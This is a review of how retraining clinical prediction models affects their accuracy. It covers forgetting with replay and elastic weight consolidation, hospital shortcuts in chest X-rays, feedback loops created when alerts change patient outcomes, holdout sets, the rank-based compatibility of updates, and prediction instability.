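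A second decision is how many records to store. If only a few are stored, training keeps reusing the same patients, and the model may fit their peculiarities and lose accuracy for similar patients. King and colleagues therefore also tested a modified version that gives replayed records less weight as more hospitals are added and uses each stored record at most once per pass through the new data.

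In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of replay separately for earlier and current groups. They divided patients in a heart disease dataset into three age groups and trained models on the youngest group first. Replay raised the average AUROC of XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, from 0.75 to 0.78 for earlier groups and from 0.84 to 0.85 for the current group. On a diabetes dataset, replay raised a different accuracy score, macro-F1, from 0.51 to 0.55 for earlier groups and from 0.60 to 0.61 for the current group.

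Some age groups may be harder to predict than others, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.84 is not a direct measure of forgetting. Comparing the same groups with and without replay is fairer, and in that comparison replay improved predictions for earlier patients without visibly worsening them for current ones. The improvement in the heart disease data was no larger than the statistical uncertainty, though the diabetes result was clearer. Cho and colleagues' own model, which keeps a fixed set of rules for describing patients and updates only how it applies them, did somewhat better than XGBoost with replay.

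The main obstacle to replay is privacy. A hospital may not be allowed to send its records to another hospital or a manufacturer, or even to keep them indefinitely for this purpose.

### Penalising changes to important parameters

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed at DeepMind, doesn't require old records during later training. It adds a penalty for moving parameters away from their old values:

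loss = error on new patients + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ,old is its value after training on the earlier patients, and the sum runs over all parameters. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply error on earlier patients would rise if that parameter changed. The developer sets λ, which determines how much the earlier patients count. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the parameters that matter most for the earlier patients.

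The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If the earlier and newer datasets are independent, the probability of a set of parameters given both is:

log P(θ given both) = log P(newer data given θ) + log P(θ given earlier data) + constant

The earlier records affect only the second term on the right. A developer who could store that term exactly could delete the records without losing anything. In a large network the term is too complicated to store, so EWC approximates it with a bell-shaped curve centred on the old parameters. The approximation treats each parameter separately and becomes less reliable as the parameters move further from their old values.

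In the one-parameter example, the approximation happens to be exact. F equals 2, the curvature of the earlier patients' error, and setting λ to 0.43 gives w = 1.3, the same answer as training on the 30:70 mix, without using any earlier records. Each cohort's error is therefore also the same as with the mix, since EWC cannot fit both cohorts exactly when they need different values of a single parameter.

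EWC is more useful when a model has spare parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and b hardly affects its error on earlier patients. Its excess error is (a − 2)² + 0.01b² on earlier patients and (a + b − 1)² on newer ones. Before retraining, a = 2 and b = 0.

| Training on newer patients | a | b | Excess error, earlier patients | Excess error, newer patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
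| None | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| No penalty | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both parameters | 1.67 | −0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EWC, with λ = 1 | 1.99 | −0.98 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |

Plain training changes both parameters equally because changing either one improves predictions for newer patients by the same amount. Penalizing changes to both parameters equally preserves some accuracy for earlier patients but prevents the model from fitting the newer ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) changes almost only b, which has little effect on predictions for earlier patients.

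Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then changed the task by shuffling the images' pixels in a fixed way. Plain training ruined performance on the first task, and penalising changes to every weight equally kept the network from learning the second properly. The network did well on both tasks with EWC. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

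### What the remedies preserved in intensive care

Results with patients are less consistent. For their benchmark, King and colleagues started with a neural network trained on MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess. They then continued its training on patients from one of four US regions and tested it on patients from both the original hospital and the new region. They repeated this for four kinds of prediction. The table shows three examples, each an average of five runs.

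| Method | Diagnosing 25 conditions, South | Death in hospital, South | Death within 24 hours, Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.662 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| EWC | 0.662 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| Standard replay | 0.728 | 0.864 | 0.839 |
| Modified replay with EWC | 0.744 | 0.864 | 0.850 |

Each figure is the average of the AUROCs at the original hospital and in the new region, so a low figure could mean that the model forgot the first or failed to learn the second. But replay mainly adds information about the original hospital, and in the first column it raised the average by 0.066. If the AUROC in the South stayed the same, the AUROC at the original hospital must have been about 0.13 higher with replay.

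Replay made much less difference to predictions of death in hospital. One likely reason is that death rates were similar, at about 13% in the original hospital and 9–14% across the regions. Rates of the 25 conditions could differ much more. Records at the original hospital listed coronary atherosclerosis for 32% of patients, compared with only 1–4% in the regions. Differences that large probably reflect how hospitals record diagnoses more than how ill their patients are. A model fitted to the way a new region records diagnoses would do badly on the original hospital's records.

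Neither remedy was reliably better than plain fine-tuning. EWC did not improve predictions of the 25 conditions in the South, and standard replay made predictions of death within 24 hours less accurate in the Northeast. Both improved predictions of the remaining length of stay in every region, as measured by kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Average kappa was 0.04–0.10 with plain fine-tuning, 0.14–0.20 with EWC and 0.17–0.23 with standard replay, but it had started at 0.33 with the original hospital alone.

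Replay has a clearer advantage over a longer sequence of hospitals. In *Continual Learning of Longitudinal Health Records*, Armstrong and Clifton (2021) trained models on data from up to 35 hospitals, one after another, to predict death in intensive care. With about five hospitals or more, EWC and similar penalties did no better than plain fine-tuning. The researchers think that penalties only delay forgetting, because each hospital adds constraints until the parameters can barely change. Replay with 256 stored records per hospital performed best, although no method matched training on all the hospitals' records together.

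These models were poor to begin with, so the comparison is of limited use to hospitals. Armstrong and Clifton measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. After training on data from 35 hospitals, one type of network scored 52.0% with plain fine-tuning and only 56.9% when trained on all the data together. The study was also an unfinished draft, and several planned experiments had not been run.

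Combining replay with EWC worked well in the sepsis study by Amrollahi and colleagues. After training at all four hospitals, their model's AUROC at Emory was still 0.93. Precision in San Diego rose from 37.3% to 39.3%, so training on other hospitals' patients slightly improved predictions for the earliest cohort. The combination also outperformed EWC alone, which suggests that replay was important to the result.

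Their method reduces the privacy problem by replaying processed data. After training at the first hospital, the researchers froze the network's first layer, which converts a patient's measurements into a set of intermediate numbers. Each hospital then passed on these numbers for a random sample of its patients and kept the original records. The layer has to stay frozen because the stored numbers would no longer match the rest of the network if it changed. Freezing it had little effect on accuracy, since retraining mostly altered the later layers anyway. EWC can in principle go further and pass on only the old parameters and their importance, but King and colleagues' version still needed stored patient records to calculate importance.

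In the *ConSurv* experiments, several existing methods for preventing forgetting did worse than plain fine-tuning, possibly because they did not account for how the different kinds of patient data interact.

### From new hospitals to newer patients

Most of these experiments move a model between hospitals or age groups. A hospital that retrains on its own recent patients may face smaller differences between earlier and newer patients, and there is less direct evidence about how much its model would forget. Armstrong and Clifton divided patients by season and found little forgetting. With most types of network, plain fine-tuning did at least as well as training on all seasons together. But they suspected that the database, which alters dates to protect patients' identities, had hidden any real seasonal pattern, and they recommended repeating the test with data from different years.

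The one-parameter example suggests that such a test would find almost no loss of accuracy on earlier patients when the best parameters have barely changed between years, because retraining then changes the model very little. The risk is greatest after an abrupt change, such as the switch in diagnosis codes that disabled the sepsis model in Boston. A hospital also has the greatest need to retrain after such a change, and accuracy on the old records matters least then if every future patient will have the new codes.

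Another approach is to avoid retraining. In *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026) keep a model's parameters fixed and give it a growing memory of labelled examples to use in each prediction. A developer adapts the model to new patients by adding some of those patients' cases to the memory. The researchers report little forgetting in tests that included handwritten digits and chest X-rays. But as with the 160 unchanged trees in the kidney injury model, keeping the parameters fixed does not guarantee that predictions stay the same. Every example added to the memory can alter the result for an earlier patient, so a hospital would still have to check the model on both earlier and newer patients after each addition.

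## Why can retraining fail even when the old records are kept?

Keeping old records in the training data limits forgetting, but retraining can still make a model worse. The new records may come from patients who differ from those the model will serve. They may also include outcomes that changed partly because clinicians acted on the model's alerts. Keeping the old records reduces the effect of both problems but does not eliminate it.

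### When more data makes a worse training set

A larger training set reduces errors due to chance. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the risk of death for one kind of patient, and the true risk there is 10%. With 100 records of these patients, its estimate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. Adding 300 records from a second hospital, where the risk is 11%, shifts the expected estimate to 10.75% but halves the typical chance error, so the estimate improves. If the risk at the second hospital is instead 20%, the expected estimate becomes 17.5%, and adding more records from there would move it closer to 20%.

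Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe this trade-off using the distance between the training data and the patients of interest. Distance here means a statistical measure of how much two sets of records differ, with 0 meaning that they have the same distribution. If n₁ of the n training records come from the original source and the rest from an added one, a simplified formula is:

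distance of training set = (n₁/n) × distance of original source + (1 − n₁/n) × distance of added source

For example, if 4,500 records at a distance of 0.5 are added to 1,500 original records at a distance of 0.1, the overall distance rises to 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4, even though every original record is kept. Real measures of distance do not average this neatly, but Shen and colleagues prove that the overall distance still rises if the added source is different enough. A greater distance raises the upper limit on a model's expected error, but whether the error itself rises depends on how much the model gains from having more records.

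They tested this with records from 12 hospitals in eICU, an American database of intensive care stays. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,500 stays to predict death and tested them on 400 others, then retrained and retested them with data from other hospitals added. The effect of the added data varied widely. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUROC of a logistic regression by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

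To predict which additions would help, the researchers trained a second model to tell one hospital's records from another's. The more confident its predictions were, the less similar they considered the two hospitals. They then added either the three most similar hospitals, the three least similar, or a mixture of all the others. The table shows the results for a logistic regression at hospital 199.

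| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Its own records | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

This measure of similarity is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the accuracy lost when a model moved between hospitals was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Comparing demographics would have been even less useful, because differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with the loss. There were also exceptions, such as hospital 443, where a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals. Because each hospital contributed only 1,500 training records, extra data could help these models more than it would help a model already trained on tens of thousands of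 local patients.

The same reasoning applies when a hospital adds its own newer records to its older ones. If care or record-keeping has changed, the older records may be the distant source, as they were in Boston after the diagnosis codes changed.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Adding data can also give a model a misleading clue. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four public datasets, treating each dataset as a hospital. They compared networks trained on one hospital's images with networks trained on two hospitals' images, and tested both on images from both hospitals. Because the test included the hospital that supplied the added images, this should have been the ideal case for adding data.

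They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the model's accuracy on the group where it was lowest. Adding images from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses (43%). The share rose to 51% when they kept the total number of training images constant, so in some cases the larger training set had masked the harm.

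Retraining can fail when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose 20% of patients X-rayed at hospital A have pneumonia but only 2% at hospital B, and that a certain faint shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A network trained only on hospital A multiplies the overall odds there, 0.25, by five and gives anyone with the shadow a risk of 56%. Once the training set also includes hospital B's images, a network that can tell the hospitals apart will fit the data better if it starts from a different risk for each. At hospital B the odds are 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, so a patient there with the same shadow now gets a risk of 9%. With a threshold of 50%, the retrained network will miss patients at hospital B whose pneumonia it used to detect.

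The 9% is a correct estimate as long as hospital B's pneumonia rate stays at 2%, so worst-group accuracy can fall even when the predicted risks are correct. But knowing which hospital a patient is in does not help distinguish the ill patients there from the healthy ones. A network that relies on the hospital's identity may put less weight on signs of disease, and its predictions will be wrong if the rate at either hospital changes.

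Networks can identify which hospital an X-ray came from using very little of the image. Compton and colleagues cropped each X-ray to a central square of 8 by 8 pixels, and a network still picked the correct hospital out of four 73% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The hospital could also be identified almost perfectly from the internal numbers of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from their training data. Disease could be identified from the same numbers with only 70–80% accuracy.

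The errors also followed the pattern that such a shortcut would produce. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, the networks became more accurate for patients whose diagnosis matched what one would guess from their hospital and less accurate for the rest. The harm was usually greatest when the disease was much rarer at the added hospital. Extra data almost always helped with detecting an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder.

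One remedy is to balance the data by removing healthy patients' images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but the two-hospital network then beat the one-hospital network in only 33 of those. Balancing also discards data, and it made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had not hurt.

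A hospital that retrains only on its own patients could have the same problem. Compton and colleagues note that combining data from departments with different scanners could create a similar clue. A new scanner could also create one if it arrives just as a disease becomes more or less common, because the network could then infer the period from the scanner and the risk from the period.

### When a successful alert changes the record

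Clinicians use predictions to prevent the events predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that influences its own outcome, and gives hospital readmission as an example. If staff give a patient extra support after discharge because the predicted risk is high, and the patient stays well, the record shows a high-risk patient who was not readmitted. A model retrained on many such records will underestimate the risk for similar patients.

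*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis, so that staff can give fluids and hydrocortisone in time. Suppose eight in ten patients with a certain pattern of vital signs will develop low blood pressure under usual care, but only two in ten will if an alert prompts early treatment. The model sends an alert when the predicted risk is at least 45%. After every ten such patients, the hospital retrains the model on all the records so far, including the original ones.

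| Patients with this pattern | Predicted risk | Alerts | Patients who develop low blood pressure | Total in all records so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten, before the model | None | 0 | 8 | 8 of 10 |
| Second ten | 80% | 10 | 2 | 10 of 20 |
| Third ten | 50% | 10 | 2 | 12 of 30 |
| Fourth ten | 40% | 0 | 8 | 20 of 40 |

The alerts prevent six cases in each of the second and third groups. But retraining on these results lowers the predicted risk to 40%, so the fourth group gets no alerts and six people develop low blood pressure that alerts would have prevented. Their cases bring the predicted risk back to 50%, and the alerts resume. Keeping the old records delayed the failure by one round. If the hospital had retrained on only the latest ten patients, the predicted risk would have fallen to 20% after the second group, and the third group would have gone without alerts.

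These records are all accurate, but they describe two different risks. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) write f(x) for the risk of a patient with characteristics x when clinicians have no score, and g(x) for the risk when they do. Clinicians need f(x) to decide whom to treat, but once a score is in use, new records show g(x).

Repeated retraining can settle on a stable prediction instead of swinging back and forth. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, where the intensity of treatment depends on the score. Retraining might settle on a prediction of 30%, which leads to moderate treatment and reduces the patient's actual risk to 30%. The prediction stays accurate, but the patient receives less treatment than an untreated risk of 50% would justify.

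### How much accuracy a model could lose

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated this process with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. HealthDay (2023) reports that after a single retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, in relative terms, at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives an example in which specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27. For every 1,000 patients who survive, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730.

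The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one and simulated its use in the next. They assumed that staff would act on a certain share of the correct predictions of death and prevent those deaths, so they picked that share of the patients at random and changed their records from "died" to "survived". They then retrained and recalibrated the model and reset its threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%. Because some patients with dangerous patterns were now recorded as survivors, the retrained model was worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, and it gave more false alarms while catching the same share of deaths.

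The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 occurred when staff prevented only 5% of correctly predicted deaths, the lowest rate simulated. The AUROC also fell, from 0.82 to 0.74. Most of the decline occurred in the first one or two rounds of retraining, after which accuracy roughly stabilised.

The loss may also be partly due to a second assumption, that staff neglect some patients because the model predicted they would survive. To represent this, the simulation changed 1% of correctly predicted survivors to deaths. If a tenth of patients die, preventing 5% of predicted deaths changes four or five records per 1,000 admissions, and neglect changes about four more. Deaths among patients who look healthy are especially hard to predict, so keeping sensitivity at 90% would require many extra alarms. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect.

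In their second scenario, a hospital deploys a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then uses the resulting records to train a model that predicts death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death that would have followed from it. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 occurred within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Preventing half of the correctly predicted injuries removed 185 of these deaths from the records. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The published loss of specificity in this scenario ranged from 8% to 15%. A model already in use could therefore cause this problem even when a developer is training a new model for the first time.

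In the third scenario, the kidney injury and death models ran at the same time without retraining, and whenever staff acted on one prediction, the simulation treated the patient's other prediction as out of date. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports a loss of 1% to 28% in "effective accuracy", the share of all predictions that were both correct and still valid. The loss was small when staff acted on few predictions. It results partly from how effective accuracy is defined, because a real treatment might leave the other prediction correct.

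### When a wrong prediction makes itself true

Feedback works in the opposite direction when a prediction leads to less treatment. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a patient who would survive with treatment but for whom a model wrongly predicts death. If doctors trust the model and switch to palliative care, the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the records, and retraining raises the predicted risk for similar patients.

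Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. After the model is retrained on those deaths, it predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Even if ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will contain no evidence of it.

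Adam and colleagues simulated this process using about 31,000 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, of which roughly 10% ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor followed the prediction, they relabelled the patient as having died. After each update they reset the alert threshold, aiming for a false positive rate of 20%, or alerts for a fifth of survivors. But the update data now included survivors relabelled as deaths, so the actual false positive rate kept rising. For a logistic regression, the AUROC stayed stable because the model's ranking of patients by risk barely changed.

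The false positive rate rose even when each update used all the records, including the original training data, but this was the slowest rise. It rose fastest when each update used only the latest records. Refitting the model on only the past year, which can be a good way to adapt to drift, was among the worst options. In another test, a model that was never updated outperformed one updated under feedback, although regular updates would have been better with clean labels.

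Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is a worst case. It assumes that patients always die when doctors follow a wrong prediction of death, and in its most severe version doctors follow every prediction. The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed only some predictions.

### What live use has shown

Feedback affects a model more strongly when its alerts change outcomes more often. In the Chicago trial of ESTOP-AKI, early specialist visits did not reduce the peak rise in creatinine, so they probably changed few of the labels that a retrained version would use.

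Two studies of live systems suggest that using a model can change the outcomes later used to retrain it. One of them, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, describes a non-randomised trial on general wards, where care guided by a model's risk scores was associated with fewer cardiac arrests and deaths in hospital. The model predicted cardiac arrest, so if the scores caused the reduction, they also changed the labels available for retraining.

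The other study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used an alert system called TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Early treatment does not remove a sepsis diagnosis, so TREWS's own labels might change little. A later model trained to predict death from the same records would be at greater risk, as in the second scenario of Vaid and colleagues.

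Neither study randomly assigned patients, so other differences in care could explain part of the benefit. The studies also did not measure what happened after retraining on the altered records. The losses of 9% to 39% therefore come only from simulations, and the loss in a working hospital could be smaller or larger.

### Recording who was treated and withholding some alerts

The simplest precaution is to log every alert and what staff did about it. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions. A developer could then exclude those patients from retraining or add an input that marks them.

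In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, neither use of the log fully restored accuracy. Models given the log as an extra input tended to rely on it too heavily, and excluding treated patients removed many of the highest-risk patients, who were already scarce. Adam and colleagues had more success with the opposite feedback loop. Dropping every new patient the model had predicted would die worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which a real hospital could not identify.

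A log also lacks the outcomes that treated patients would have had without treatment. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that hospitals often treat everyone above a risk threshold. There may then be no comparable untreated patients from whom to estimate the risk without treatment. If clinicians leave some high-risk patients untreated, they usually have a reason, such as signs of recovery that are not in the record, so those patients are a misleading substitute for the rest.

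Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score from a random sample of patients, called a holdout set, to create a proper comparison group. These patients receive the care they would have had without the model, and the developer retrains on their records alone. The method preserves f(x), but it denies some people a score that might have helped them.

They estimate this harm for a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. In a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the holdout set was about 10,000 women, or 2.6%. With fewer, the updated score would be less accurate for everyone else. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the women held out, compared with about 8,200 expected in the whole population. The numbers are illustrative,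 partly because the researchers had to use synthetic data in place of the score's original training records.

They argue on ethical grounds that a holdout set confines the harm to a small group, while the alternatives eventually give everyone less accurate scores. This argument is stronger for large populations. Under one of their assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. A hospital with 4,000 pregnancies rather than 400,000 would then need to hold out about 1,000 women, a quarter of its patients.

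The harm from withholding an alert also depends on what the alert does. Withholding one with no proven benefit may do patients little harm and can establish whether it works, but withholding an effective warning of septic shock could lead to deaths within hours. Hospitals that run a randomised trial anyway can use its control group as a source of outcomes unaffected by the alert. Chen and colleagues also consider pausing the treatment programme for everyone, but this could mean furloughing or reassigning the team that delivers it.

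Other methods avoid withholding alerts at random but need stronger assumptions. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, which ideally require data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, a developer must assume that the data include every important reason doctors treated one patient and not another. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) instead compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly alike except for the alert. The method allows for updates to the model and gave stable results in simulations with 3,000 patients. But this comparison is most informative about patients near the threshold. The patients at highest risk, whose labels a successful alert changes most, are usually far above it.

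## Can an update harm some patients while average accuracy improves?

A change in AUROC reflects only the net effect of an update. If an update corrects the order of 20 pairs of patients and reverses 15 pairs that were already right, the AUROC rises as much as if the update had corrected five pairs and reversed none. A model can therefore become more accurate on average while ranking some patients less accurately than before. When researchers extended the veterans' kidney injury model to Michigan, they knew which group to check for a loss of accuracy. Within a single population, the patients whose predictions get worse may not belong to any group that a developer would think to check.

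### Pairs that an update reverses

Ötles and colleagues propose a measure called rank-based compatibility, which counts the reversed pairs separately. It uses the same pairs of patients as the AUROC:

C = Σ oᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ ÷ Σ oᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is 1 if the old model orders a pair correctly and 0 otherwise, uᵢⱼ is the same for the updated model, and the sums run over all pairs. C is therefore the share of the old model's correctly ordered pairs that the updated model also orders correctly. In Ötles and colleagues' eleven-patient example, the update raises the number of correctly ordered pairs from 26 to 28. Of these, 25 are correct in both models, so C is 25/26, or 0.96. The update corrects three of the old model's four errors and makes one new error.

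The two AUROCs limit how low compatibility can fall. The updated model misorders a share of all pairs equal to 1 − AUROC new. At worst, every one of these errors falls on a pair that the old model had right. Subtracting them from the old model's correct pairs and dividing by the old AUROC gives the lower bound:

C ≥ (AUROC old + AUROC new − 1) ÷ AUROC old

The bound applies when both models are better than chance and the update is at least as accurate as the old model. If the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the bound is 0.65 ÷ 0.80 = 0.8125, so the update could reverse up to 18.75% of the pairs the old model ordered correctly. The table compares three possible updates, all with an AUROC of 0.85, using counts per 100 pairs.

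| Update | Still right | Newly wrong | Newly right | Still wrong | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 65 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 0.81 |
| New errors unrelated to old ones | 68 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Best case | 80 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 1.00 |

Real updates tend to be closer to the best case, probably because the old and new models learn similar patterns. In tests on predicting deaths in intensive care, ordinary updates had an average compatibility of 0.947 and an AUROC of about 0.84. This means they reversed roughly one in 19 of the patient pairs that the old model had ranked correctly.

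The number of reversed pairs does not show how many patients changed position, because one patient who drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom can account for as many reversed pairs as hundreds of swaps between neighbours. Compatibility measures how much of the old model's correct ranking an update has undone, but a developer still has to find out which patients moved.

### What clinicians have learned to expect

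The idea of compatibility comes from research on how people use automated advice. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a 95% accurate model to predict readmissions and learns to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a 98% accurate version that makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make worse decisions for these patients than before.

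In an experiment to test whether this could happen, online workers played a game with 150 rounds. In each round, a worker could accept a program's recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer for no reward. Halfway through, the program's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers did worse than those who kept the old program when the update introduced new kinds of error, and better when it didn't. The workers could learn only when to trust the program, whereas a doctor can also examine the patient, so the effect might be smaller in a hospital.

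Bansal and colleagues' measure counts patients instead of pairs. It gives the share of the old model's correctly classified patients that the updated model also classifies correctly, so it depends on the alert threshold the developer sets. Ötles and colleagues give an example in which both models rank every patient perfectly, yet this measure can be 1/2, 3/4 or 1 depending on the updated model's threshold, while rank-based compatibility is 1 in all three cases. They suggest using Bansal and colleagues' measure for alerts with a fixed threshold and rank-based compatibility for scores that staff use to prioritise patients.

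### Training an update to preserve correct rankings

Ordinary training pays no attention to the old model's predictions. Ötles and colleagues add them to the loss function:

loss = α × prediction error + (1 − α) × (1 − smoothed C)

The developer sets how much accuracy counts relative to compatibility by choosing α, a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent requires a quantity that changes gradually, but C jumps whenever two patients swap places in the risk ranking. The smoothed version therefore replaces each "right" or "wrong" with a number between 0 and 1 that rises steadily with the difference between the two patients' predicted risks.

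They tested this on 8,577 patients in MIMIC-III. They trained the old model on 1,000 patients and the updated models on 5,000, then tested on the rest. Over 40 repetitions with α at 0.5, the new loss raised average compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). This means the share of pairs that the old model ranked correctly and the update reversed fell from 5.3% to 3.4%. The AUROC was 0.009 lower than with ordinary updates. That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval also allows for a loss of up to 0.030.

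Those averages suggest that the more compatible updates avoided some new errors but corrected fewer old ones. In one repetition, the old model's AUROC was 0.805. If that was typical, ordinary updates made about 4.3 new errors and 7.5 corrections per 100 pairs, while the more compatible updates made about 2.7 new errors and 5.0 corrections.

### When a reversal is a correction

An exact copy of the old model has a perfect compatibility score of 1 but improves nothing. Compatibility neither penalises nor credits an update for correcting old errors. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, therefore also report the share of the old model's misordered pairs that the update corrects, which is 3/4 in the eleven-patient example and 0 for a copy.

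Some of the reversals that count against an update may be improvements. Suppose one patient has a true risk of 10% and another 30%, and the old model wrongly ranks the first above the second. If only one of them has the event, there is a 21% chance that it is the first patient, in which case the old model's ordering counts as correct. An update that estimates both risks perfectly will rank the second patient higher, and its ordering will count as wrong. Compatibility below 1 is therefore not always a fault, and a developer who insists on 1 would preserve the orderings that the old model got right by chance as well as those that reflected the patients' true risks.

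Research on other uses of machine learning supports the same conclusion. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) distinguishes changes that correct an error from "negative flips", in which a correct prediction becomes wrong. It reports that an update can't learn from new data if it matches the old model too closely, and that eliminating all negative flips is infeasible even on small datasets.

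A developer can tell an update's corrections from its new errors in stored records because the outcomes are known, but a clinician usually cannot do this for a current patient. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell why the new version gives a different answer from the old one for the same inputs. Users therefore cannot judge whether the change is an improvement, and may assume that the latest version is right.

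### How much predictions change by chance

Some patients' predictions change even when a developer retrains a model on the same data. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training records. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, using Stanford's records of about 1.6 million people. They trained a network ten times to predict emergency admissions within 30 days, changing only the random seed, which determines these choices.

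The AUROC stayed close to 0.91, but the lists of highest-risk patients differed between runs, especially when the lists were short. This matters if a care manager has time to call only a few people a month. Among the 30 patients at highest risk, the proportion of each gender varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. The researchers also compared full rankings using Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings. Based on their figures, two runs ordered about 97% of patient pairs the same way for emergency admissions, but only 79% for admissions due to diabetes, which were extremely rare. Logistic regression was more stable in both cases.

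Averaging the predictions of ten networks halved the variation in gender and made the ranking for emergency admissions more stable than logistic regression's, without reducing accuracy. However, a hospital has to train, store and run ten networks instead of one.

New training data usually adds more variation to predictions than a new random seed. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained several models 100 times each on simulated patients with known true risks. The models had nearly the same overall accuracy, about 73%, when trained on 500 patients. The table shows the range that contained the middle 95% of predictions for a typical person with a true risk of 40–50%.

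| What changed between training runs | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A new sample of 500 patients | 26 points | 49 points |
| A new sample of 5,000 patients | 8 points | 15 points |
| Only the random seed, same 500 patients | 0 points | 14 points |

Miller and Blume describe the effect of the random seed as comparable to that of new data, but with 500 patients it was less than a third as large. Using records from a large clinical trial, they also found that predictions of death after a heart attack varied more with neural networks than with logistic regression. Much of the variation in these predictions affected patients whose risk was far above the 7% treatment threshold, so it often left the treatment decision unchanged.

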